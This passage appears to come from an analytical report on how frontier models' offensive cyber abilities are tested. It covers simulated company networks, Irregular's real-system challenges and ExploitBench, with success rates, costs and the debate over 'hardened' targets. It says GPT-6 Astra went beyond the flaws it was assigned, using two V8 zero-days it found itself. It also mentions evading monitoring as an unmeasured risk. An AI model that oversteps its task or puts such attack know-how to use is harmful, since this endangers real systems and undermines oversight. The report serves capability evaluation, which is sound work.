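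In a separate test on 15 real web applications, GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of the 110 flaws without hints and 32.1% when told which pages contained them. Also telling it the type of each flaw raised the rate only to 33.0%. GPT-5.5 found fewer of the flaws deeper in an application, detecting 35% of those two interactions away from the start page and 11% of those six away.

The records show some of the failures that Irregular's design is meant to detect. Agents spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness. In one range, the intended route was to break into the company's internal wiki, search it for passwords, use them to enter the code repository and find a flaw in one of the programs there. Agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it thoroughly, so they never found the rest of the route. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for this kind of work, failed at the same point.

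Results also varied a lot between attempts. On one machine, GPT-5.5 failed when it relied on a ready-made attack tool, but got in on another attempt by writing its own exploit. Across three attempts, it gained control of 43.9% of the targets at least once without hints, and 68.3% with the full hints.

Several features of the test probably lowered the scores. GLM-5.1's attempts without hints averaged 111 of the 120 minutes allowed, so the time limit must have cut many of them short. A faster connection to the same model might have improved its score. Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 attempts, which Liu and colleagues excluded, leaving less data on that model. The prompt also told agents that taking over many machines was usually better than gaining full control of one, which may not suit an attacker who wants a single database.

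GPT-5.5's 31.7% is a share of targets across eight networks, while AISI's figure of 2 or 3 successes in 10 on The Last Ones is the number of complete attacks on one network. The two tests also used different budgets and agent software, so the results aren't comparable.

As with Cybench, publishing the ranges lets outsiders check them for mistakes. For example, the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of targets out of 41, but the paper reports 43 machines on the attack routes, and anyone can look for the reason in the released files.

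Openness also makes contamination likely. The paper's prompts name some of the weaknesses in one range, and its text describes parts of several attack routes. The agents also have internet access for installing extra tools, so they could look up the benchmark during a test.

Another risk is that people can use the ranges to train models as well as test them, because realistic networks with automatic scoring are a good place for a model to practise attacks. Liu and colleagues reduced a different danger by reporting the previously unknown flaws in their web applications to the developers before including them. For some, they waited until the developers had fixed the flaw.

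### What the ranges left out

AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. It didn't extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because its first two ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, defensive software might have deleted the agent's tools on the first machine, or an employee might have noticed the intrusion and changed the stolen passwords. The risk of being caught also compounds over many steps. If each of 32 steps carried a 3% chance that someone would notice the agent and shut it out, an agent that made no mistakes would still finish only 38% of the time.

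In early 2025, AISI's Ghanem said that the ability to avoid a monitoring system was "probably the first thing" to check when evaluating these risks, but AISI's first published range results, a year later, didn't measure it. Irregular's scenarios and some of the Fudan ranges do include monitoring or defenders, but their overall success rates don't show how many attacks a real security team would have stopped.

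Most important, the designers of these ranges planted a route for the agent to find. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI listed the "intentional attack path" among the differences between The Last Ones and a real network. A planted route guarantees that the goal is reachable, and it limits the skill required, because the designers choose weaknesses that they know an attacker can use. AISI later used a range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every completed run.

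## Tests on real software and devices

Most of the tests described so far have a solution the designers already know. Evaluators can give the same test to each new model, but the test is artificial.

Testers can instead try a model on software that people use every day. Success is hard to dismiss, because the model may find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Such tests make poor benchmarks, though. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the outcome depends on the program chosen, the timing, the tools used and luck. Once someone has published the flaw, the next model may reproduce the published answer instead of finding the flaw itself. Finding a flaw also doesn't mean it can be used in an attack, because the faulty code may not run in a normal installation, or an attacker may have no way to reach it.

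FrontierCyber, which Irregular introduced in June 2026, tests models on real systems. Each model gets the same target, starting point and goal, and has to work out for itself how to break in.

### The parts of a challenge

In one FrontierCyber challenge, the model has to copy a file from the Downloads folder of a physical phone running real apps. Irregular calls the phone the environment. Other environments include routers, databases such as PostgreSQL and MongoDB, browsers, and programs that process images or video. Small details of the environment matter because one extra app or browser extension can open a new route of attack.

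The objective is to copy the file. Irregular sets this objective before the run and uses it for every model. Other objectives are running code on a server, reading someone's messages or staying on a device after it restarts.

The configuration is what the model starts with, including its access, tools, information and budget. In the Downloads challenge, the model controls an app that has no special permissions. In a harder kind of phone challenge, the model can attack the phone only by sending it a text message.

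To verify success, Irregular hides a flag, as in a capture-the-flag task. The flag might be in a file, a database entry or the state of a device. Irregular can check the result without knowing the route to the flag.

Models attempting the Downloads challenge listed the parts of the phone's system that might have the access they needed, picked a few, reverse-engineered their code and looked for a flaw. In a text-message challenge, one model tried to use the message to trigger the phone's voice assistant, a route the test allowed without its designers having to think of it.

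Some challenges use an older version of a program with a publicly known flaw, which security researchers call an N-day. The model still has to work out how to exploit the flaw in that particular setup. Irregular labels these challenges separately within the suite because they measure exploitation rather than discovery.

### Predicted difficulty and partial credit

Irregular writes each challenge without knowing the solution, so it knows less about how hard the challenge will be than a designer who plants a flaw. It therefore predicts the difficulty before any model tries the challenge, and rates it Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite.

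The prediction depends on factors such as how readable the code is, how closely researchers have examined it, how often flaws have turned up and how many steps the attack will probably take. For a phone, Irregular starts from the most similar piece of software, such as a browser if the attack has to come through a web link. It then multiplies that software's score by factors for the entry point, the objective and the device's settings. After the runs, it compares the predictions with what the models achieved.

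A model may also find a real flaw and still miss the objective, so Irregular leaves markers that reveal partial progress. For instance, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are on the phone. Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning during a browser challenge, the model has probably reached information outside the browser's permitted area. Experts review such cases with help from an AI grader, which Irregular calibrates against their judgements.

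Irregular's public reports on individual models count only full solutions. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed 140 challenges, and readers can't tell in how many of those it found a real flaw.

### Snapshots

Real systems also change. A challenge on the latest version may become harder when the maker fixes a flaw, and a challenge that tested discovery may test only exploitation after someone publishes a flaw. Irregular deals with this by freezing the suite in dated snapshots, each with a fixed list of challenges, software versions, objectives and scoring rules.

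It advises comparing models only on the same snapshot and at the same time. A model tested in September may have an advantage over one tested in June, even on an unchanged snapshot, because knowledge of the snapshot's flaws may have spread in between.

### Results from two reports

Irregular has published FrontierCyber results in two reports, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on GPT-6 Astra. The counts by band for the first come from OpenAI's system card for Sol:

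| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.5, first report | GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | GPT-5.6 Sol, second report | GPT-6 Astra, second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 (7%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 5 of 80 (6%) | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 3 of 69 (4%) | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 11 of 205 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

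The totals in the first report differ between the two models because some devices weren't available for every run. Irregular reported each model's success rate with the scaffold that worked best for it, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

Sol's two scores show why snapshots matter. The second report covered 29 more challenges than the first, and Sol solved 15 more. If Irregular had only added challenges and Sol's results on the original ones had stayed the same, Sol would have solved about half of the new ones, more than five times its earlier rate. So something else probably changed, perhaps the challenges, the scaffold or the version of Sol. News about the flaws could also have helped, but less easily, because OpenAI reports that Irregular ran the later tests without public internet access.

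On the same snapshot, Astra solved about two and a half times the share of challenges that Sol did, which is a large improvement. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's first score would make the increase look almost fourfold. Across all of Irregular's suites, a solution with Astra cost roughly a third of what it cost with Sol, assuming equal prices per token. Irregular doesn't give dates for the two models' runs, so readers can't check that the comparison meets Irregular's own rule about timing.

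Results on OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench support the same conclusion. It has 22 challenges on software resembling what OpenAI uses to contain and filter programs, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and Sol on one.

### Whether the bands work

Sol's success rates in the second report rise with predicted difficulty, from 14% on Easy to 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard, when they should fall. The rise means little, because the standard error of the 3-point gap between Easy and Hard would be about 7 percentage points if the second snapshot had about as many challenges in those two bands as the first. But even a flat pattern is a problem, because it means Irregular could learn almost nothing from a challenge's label about whether Sol would solve it.

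The difficulty labels predicted Astra's results better. It solved a much larger share of the Easy challenges than of the others, though it also solved more of the Hard challenges than the Medium ones. That 9-point gap could be chance, but both models' results give some reason to doubt that Irregular can tell Medium from Hard in advance.

One possible reason is that people and models find different things difficult. A large, obscure program may tire a human researcher but hardly slow a model down. Known flaws may also be unevenly spread across the bands. And if several challenges use the same program with different objectives, a model might solve them all by exploiting one useful flaw, which would make the rate for a band erratic.

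Irregular says that a single prediction can be wrong and that capability should be judged across the whole suite. The totals are therefore safer to use than the rates for each difficulty band. Astra's 39% on Hard doesn't mean it can break into 39% of the systems that experts would find hard.

No model solved an Elite challenge, but there were only seven, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a 40% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 3% of the time. The result does suggest that Elite challenges are harder for Astra than Hard ones, since at its Hard success rate it would also have had only about a 3% chance of solving none. It is almost no evidence of this for Sol, which would have failed all seven more than a quarter of the time with a 17% chance of solving each.

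### What the models found

One flaw Sol found was in a widely used open-source database server. It let someone with a restricted, read-only account bypass the permission system and run commands on the machine with the same privileges as the database. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would need several days to find and exploit it.

Irregular had run the same kind of test on GPT-5.5, which had also found the most severe flaws in that evaluation. Irregular concluded that the ability already existed in the previous generation. Without that comparison, Sol's discovery might have looked like proof of a major advance.

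In another challenge, Sol had to run code outside a sandboxed runtime, a program that executes other code while keeping it isolated. In the runtime's source code repository, Sol found a fix merged 55 minutes before the test began. It suspected that the fix closed a security hole that was still open in the installed version. It was right, and it captured the flag five hours after the merge. The fix didn't reach a release until four days later, so users couldn't yet protect themselves by updating.

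Irregular calls this an "ε-day" vulnerability, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. The developers had in effect pointed out the flaw, so Sol's achievement was to recognise its importance and build an attack quickly. This ability is a concern for defenders even if models never find another zero-day, because open-source projects routinely publish fixes before their users can install them. The configuration also mattered, since without a current copy of the repository Sol would have had to find the flaw some other way.

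Astra's findings in the second report included another serious database flaw, which Irregular reproduced in several release lines, including the latest. Astra also found a much milder problem on an up-to-date phone, where an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. The total of 86 counts each solved challenge equally, however serious the flaw. It is not a count of zero-days, because some challenges involve known flaws, and Irregular doesn't say how many of the solutions did.

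Astra also found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and used it to run its own code. For this challenge, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which normally separates a web page from the rest of the computer. In an ordinary browser, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox. Tests on real software can therefore leave out some of its usual protections, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

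### Benchmarks of known vulnerabilities

Public benchmarks built on known vulnerabilities avoid many of these problems. Their designers know that each flaw exists, can check the answer and can give every model the same version of the software for years. But these benchmarks usually don't test whether a model can find the flaw without help.

The tests also differ in which part of the job they leave to the model. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. In *CyberGym*, the model mainly has to reproduce a flaw from a written description, while in *ExploitGym* it has to produce a working attack.

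| Test | What the model learns about the flaw | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A written description | An input that reproduces the flaw |
| SEC-bench Pro | Its broad type and the relevant source files | An input that triggers the flaw |
| ExploitBench | A description and the developers' fix | Up to 16 separate capabilities, ending with running code |
| ExploitGym | A description and an input that triggers it | Running code by means of that flaw |
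| FrontierCyber | Nothing, in challenges that test discovery | The security objective |

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, argue that a pass-or-fail score doesn't show where models get stuck. Most of the difficulty is in getting from crashing a program, which is a nuisance, to running code in it, which gives the attacker control. The 41 flaws in their benchmark are all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw against the version of V8 in use, even when the flaw is already public.

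The fix shows the model which lines were faulty, so it can work out how to reach them mostly by reading the code. The model then has to trigger the flaw and turn the resulting error into controlled access to the engine's memory. V8's internal sandbox confines memory errors to one region, and the model has to get past it before it can run code freely. ExploitBench leaves this sandbox on but runs the engine by itself, so, as in Irregular's browser challenge, the model doesn't face the separate sandbox around the web page.

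The grader tests each capability with a small challenge. For example, it might put a random number in memory and check whether the model's exploit can read it. The number and the memory layout change over three rounds, so the model can't pass by reusing an address that worked once.

Lee and Brumley gave nine models three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws four of them took to each stage in at least one attempt:

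| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 16 |
| Gained control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Got information or access beyond it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark that counted only crashes would have put Mythos Preview moderately ahead of GPT-5.5, at 37 to 27, but at the last stage Mythos Preview led 18 to 0. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley let it work in OpenAI's coding tool. More turns probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because the weaker models often stalled with many turns left.

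Mythos Preview's attempts cost $204 on average, so 123 attempts cost about $25,000. That is roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited, far below Google's reward.

OpenAI saw a similar weakness in Sol when it let the model search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software for days at a time. Sol found credible leads, but it had trouble judging which to pursue and turning crashes into controlled access. A model can therefore be good at finding bugs and still fail most FrontierCyber challenges, which also require it to exploit them.

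### Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench

AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

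The 32% score counts partial progress, so it is not the share of flaws that Kimi K3 could exploit. Five of the 16 capabilities involve only reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. On the benchmark's usual scoring, a model that achieved those five every time and none of the others would score 31%.

The institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability also has an unusually wide margin of error, because it rests on this one benchmark. All 41 tasks concern the same engine and come with the fix. They are good evidence that Kimi K3 was behind in writing exploits, but they don't show how well it finds flaws.

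Six weeks after that assessment, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. OpenAI gives full marks for a flaw if the model runs its own code in any of five attempts. Astra therefore did this at least once for each of the 41 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. The benchmark was saturated less than four months after Lee and Brumley published it.

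Because of possible contamination, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still ran its own code far more often than Sol on this set, and used far fewer tokens. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score on this set as 39% and presents it as a fall from 100%. Some of that fall may be real, since memory can't have helped with these flaws. But the two figures may measure different things. If 39% is the share of all attempts in which Astra ran its own code, Astra could still have succeeded at least once in five attempts on up to 92% of the flaws (1 − 0.61^5).

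Astra didn't always limit itself to the flaws it was given. During the test on the newer set, it discovered two zero-days in V8 and used them in its attacks. Some of its successes therefore involved discovering flaws as well as exploiting them, although OpenAI had set out to measure exploitation.

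## Performance against hardened targets

A hardened target is a system set up to resist attack. In April 2026, AISI couldn't say whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because AISI's simulated networks had no defenders or defensive software. Evaluators have since tested several models on better-protected targets, and their results seem to contradict each other. In September, Irregular reported that it had not seen GPT-6 Astra successfully attack a fully hardened target. In December, AISI reported that the same model had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. The results differ partly because evaluators use "hardened" to mean quite different things.

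### Three meanings of "hardened"

A hardened product is a single program or device with current patches and all its protections switched on. A browser, for example, counts as hardened only if its content sandbox is on.

A hardened network is a group of machines that a company has configured according to good security practice. Accounts have only the permissions they need, firewalls divide the network into sections, and each machine runs security software. The products may be ordinary, because much of the protection comes from how the company sets up and connects them.

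A defended network also has people watching it. They can lock a stolen account or disconnect a machine during an attack, so the attacker has to find a way through without being noticed.

OpenAI uses "hardened" in two ways in its definition of the "Critical" level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, which is mostly a test against products. It also qualifies if it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. Such an attack usually involves a network.

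The main results from 2026 fall under two of the three meanings:

| Reported | Model | Target | Kind of target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | A patched, properly configured sandbox | Hardened product | Failed |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular's real-system tests and OpenAI's long searches | Hardened product | Clear limitations |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | A browser and an operating system, tested by OpenAI | Hardened product | Compromised both, with a correction about missing protections |
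| September | GPT-6 Astra | Irregular's "fully hardened" targets | Hardened product | No success |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI's Zero Energy range | Hardened network | Solved in every completed run |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 | AISI's Doing Life range | Hardened network | 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 |

Irregular's place in the table is a matter of interpretation, because it doesn't define "hardened" in either of its reports and its verdicts cover all three of its test suites. But its September verdict most likely refers to products, since it directly follows a remark about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

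### Hardened products from April to September

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported that the model failed to find a new exploit in a patched, properly configured sandbox. It did much better in the Firefox test, which supplied crashes to start from, and on ExploitBench, which supplied the developers' fixes. The sandbox test supplied neither. One failure is weak evidence of a firm limit, since a longer search might have succeeded, but it fits the pattern of the model doing better when testers remove some of the difficulty.

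In July, Irregular concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol still had "clear limitations against hardened targets". OpenAI had seen similar limits when Sol searched well-protected software for days but struggled to turn crashes into controlled access.

Sol had also found a serious flaw in several current phone models from a major vendor, including phones with the latest security updates, which may seem at odds with Irregular's verdict. A malicious app could use the flaw to read, change or delete other apps' files, and the owner only had to install the app. To find the flaw, Sol listed every app on the phone, then examined the components that handle downloads, the clipboard and media files, using its own software to extract and disassemble their code.

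These phones were fully patched, and Irregular says the systems in its FrontierCyber suite keep the defences they have in normal use. Irregular must therefore mean something stricter than "up to date" when it calls a target hardened. The term may depend partly on where the attack starts. Sol's attack began with an app already on the phone and crossed only the barrier between apps. Taking over the same phone with only a text message would require getting past several more barriers. Without a definition, readers can't tell which of Irregular's challenges count as hardened, or how many of those a model has tried.

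In September, OpenAI reported stronger results from expert-led tests, in which GPT-6 Astra compromised a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding describes Astra's discoveries in browser and operating-system targets as exploitable zero-days that it found autonomously. However, OpenAI's account included a correction stating that the first build it tested had lacked some protections.

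The correction matters because each missing protection removes an obstacle for the attacker. In Irregular's browser challenge, for example, Astra didn't have to get past the content sandbox, which might have been harder than finding the first flaw. An attack on an incomplete build is therefore evidence about the finished product only if it still works with the missing protections restored.

OpenAI's tests and Irregular's also measure different things. If a model breaks into a target that an expert chose, it is capable of such an attack, but the result doesn't show how often it would succeed against other products. Irregular's suite is better for estimating that rate because Irregular sets the targets and objectives before the runs. Astra failed most of the suite's challenges above the Easy band.

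### How AISI built Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). SpecterOps, which had helped build The Last Ones, also helped build Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review the security design.

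Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, cites AISI's technical report in describing a network with three separate Active Directory forests, one for the company's ordinary business, one for managing the network, and one for research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for controlling accounts and computers. A forest is an installation of it that normally has its own administrators, so an attacker who takes over the business forest doesn't automatically control the research one.

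The range also has many of the protections that security guides recommend. Users log in through a single sign-on system. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, which makes them less likely to leave powerful passwords on ordinary machines. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, so an intruder can't easily tamper with it. Security software on the individual machines, called endpoint protection, tries to block malicious programs.

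Most importantly, AISI didn't plant a route for the models to find, so nothing guaranteed that an attacker could reach the goal, unlike in The Last Ones.

Each model started on a virtual computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. It could connect to the network but had no login for any of the three forests. The goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. To prove it had done so, the model had to recover the built-in administrator account's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for that section. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI also kept internet access off, so the models couldn't look up recent flaws or download extra tools.

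### The results on Zero Energy

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even if AISI had counted that run as a failure, the model's success rate would have been 92%.

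GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Many headlines gave its time as about five hours, but a typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9 also objects to coverage that compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, because building a network and breaking into one are different jobs.

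A larger token budget doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded where earlier models might have failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million AISI had allowed Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, an easier range that Mythos Preview finished in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's agent software may have improved since then, but Sol's failure on Zero Energy suggests most of the gain came from the models. However, AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

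The way the Astra models worked seems to have struck AISI most. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired an existing one. Their work drew on cryptography, operating system internals and the analysis of network protocols, the rules machines follow when they communicate. AISI had never seen this behaviour in its ranges before. Its earlier networks may not have required it, since a model that can follow a planted route has little need to do original research.

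Both perfect records are strong evidence about this one network. By the calculation used earlier for small samples, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 74% or higher, and 11 in 11 with about 72% or higher. The records are much weaker evidence about other networks. If all 23 successful runs depended on the same weakness, a company without it might be far harder to attack.

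A single network can also exaggerate the difference between two models. Sol averaged 27% on Irregular's long scenarios and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, but on Zero Energy Sol scored zero and Astra scored 100%. One obstacle that Sol never gets past and Astra always does would be enough to produce this gap. AISI has said it can't put a precise number on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so it can't use the result to calculate how large the improvement is.

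OpenAI's best models saturated the range the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Success rates can no longer show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, but evaluators can still compare the models on time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long and cost about 60% less.

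### What made the range easier than planned

AISI misconfigured the range's router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services and the servers that control accounts. AISI had intended them to take over outward-facing machines first. The models still had no passwords, but in effect they started where an attacker with a foothold would.

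The runs therefore show that the Astra models could take control of a hardened network's most sensitive section when starting from inside the network, but not that they could have broken in from outside, because the mistake let them skip that stage.

The misconfigured router also means that Zero Energy wasn't quite the well-configured network AISI had planned. Real companies make such mistakes too, and an expert review of the design evidently didn't prevent this one. Noticing and using an accidental weakness is a valuable skill. But the network would have been harder to attack with a properly configured router, and these runs can't show how much harder.

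Some standard protections were also missing. AISI turned off Windows' virtualization-based security, which uses the processor to isolate sensitive parts of the system, because it didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This disabled Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in isolated memory, and may have made it easier to steal credentials along the way. But Credential Guard isn't designed to protect the central account database, so it might not have protected the hash that the models had to recover.

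The machines' software was also slightly out of date. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, but the machines had only the patches available before September. A careful company would have installed newer ones by then. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up what the newer patches fixed, but they could still have found some of the same flaws themselves.

Other differences from a real company could have helped or hindered the models. Zero Energy is small, which gave the models less to search through, but it has no real users to deceive and no forgotten old systems to exploit. It also runs entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI calls unusual today because most organisations use cloud services to manage their logins.

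The Zero Energy range was hardened and had automated endpoint protection, but it had no security team or AI system to respond to alarms. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team some time to notice the attack.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better agent software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all improve them. AISI's description is reasonable for this range, but not for networks with the missing protections restored, where the same models might do worse.

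### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the open-weight lag

A week after the Zero Energy results, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares two models from other developers on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Mythos 5 is a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026, and AISI treats it as representative of the best closed models of that month.

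One of the ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows baseline security guidance. According to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026), every machine runs real-time antivirus software, and the network signs its traffic and blocks weaker login methods. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished Doing Life in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Neither model finished Zero Energy.

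The two scores are too uncertain to show that the models are equally good at this range. The 95% interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. The models also performed similarly on the other ranges, which makes AISI's conclusion more convincing than it would be from these scores alone.

Both models used the same agent setup, without internet access. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled but tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through Moonshot's online service. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. The test therefore shows that the two have similar ability, but the public can use that ability much more easily with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can also download and modify it, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

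Faisal puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. If that covers only the successful run itself, an attacker would pay more per success on average, because most runs on Doing Life failed. If every run cost $42 and 30% succeeded, each success would cost an average of $140, which is still cheap compared with hiring a skilled person.

AISI uses such comparisons to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July, it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so it trailed Mythos 5 by four or five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

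However, the lag depends on which closed model first had the ability. Epoch AI notes that Mythos 5 was only modestly better on cyber benchmarks than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, the lag would be six or seven months. That figure and the four-month one both fall within the range AISI gave earlier, so the uncertainty doesn't undermine AISI's conclusion, but a claim of exactly four months is too precise.

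Even with a steady lag, openly available models are becoming more dangerous. In the July tests published by NIST, the earlier Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and never managed to run its own code on ExploitBench. Within a few months, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, could sometimes get through a network with antivirus software and no weak login methods. AISI had warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have repeated them on these ranges.

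OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match its performance on Zero Energy between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation. A developer could catch up faster by training on realistic simulated networks, or might never catch up if the Astra models depended on much more computing power. Still, the estimate suggests that companies have only months before attackers can get this ability without any safeguards.

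### Whether Irregular and AISI disagree

Irregular and AISI both tested GPT-6 Astra without its usual safeguards, but their tests have little else in common:

| | Irregular's real-system tests | AISI's Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Individual programs and devices | A small company network |
| Starting position | Varies, for example an installed app with no special permissions | Network access without a login, plus unintended access to internal services |
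| Objective | Varies, for example copying a file or running code | Recovering one administrator's password hash |
| Effort | Budget per run not stated | Median successful run of 42.6 hours, costing $429 |
| Published | September 2026 | December 2026 |
| Result | 86 of 226 challenges solved, but no success against "fully hardened" targets | 11 of 11 completed runs solved |

A model can succeed against a hardened network and still fail against a hardened product, because a network usually gives an attacker more choices. If a network has 20 services and a model has an independent 10% chance of finding a usable weakness in each, it will find at least one 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). If a browser has three layers of protection and the model has an independent 50% chance of getting through each, it will get through all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5^3), even though each layer is easier to beat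 than any one service.

Real attacks are more complicated than this example, since an intruder in a network also has to get through several barriers in a row, and a browser has many components that might contain a flaw. But the example shows why AISI's result doesn't refute Irregular's. Zero Energy's designers had to secure every service and every connection between them, and one mistake in the router weakened the whole system.

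The budgets may also have affected the results. GPT-6 Astra's median solution on Zero Energy took nearly two days. If Irregular's runs were much shorter, some of the model's failures in them might reflect the time limit rather than the target's protections. AISI could also have used a later version of the model or better agent software.

The two organisations' findings are therefore compatible, but Irregular's verdict doesn't establish a general limit on GPT-6 Astra. Irregular wrote only that the abilities it observed didn't extend to fully hardened targets. If a well-configured network counts as a hardened target, Astra has clearly defeated one.

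OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests are harder to reconcile with Irregular's verdict, because they involved the same model, the same month and the same kind of target. OpenAI's experts may have chosen different products or given Astra longer to work. Or Irregular may have a stricter standard for "fully hardened", and the correction to OpenAI's account shows how easily a test can fall short of such a standard. Whether Astra can reliably defeat hardened products is therefore less certain than whether it can take over a network like Zero Energy.

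### Which earlier limits have fallen

In April, AISI had evidence of models succeeding only on small, weakly defended networks with a planted attack route. By December, two models could take over a better-protected network without a planted route, and endpoint protection hadn't stopped them. The need for a planted route had been one of the main reasons to doubt that success on earlier ranges would carry over to real companies, but that objection is now much weaker for OpenAI's best models.

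Sandboxes, which limited Mythos Preview in April, are also less of a barrier to newer models. The sandbox test used for Mythos Preview was private, so later results aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has similar targets. GPT-6 Astra did far better than Sol on that benchmark but still failed more than half of the challenges, so a sandbox can still be a serious obstacle.

Zero Energy also didn't require the models to get past a security team, keep their access after a defender found them, or cause any damage once they controlled the research section. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It plans to test whether models can break in from outside in the next version of the range. Some runs will start outside the network and others from an existing foothold, so that AISI can measure the two stages separately.

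## Stealth and operational security

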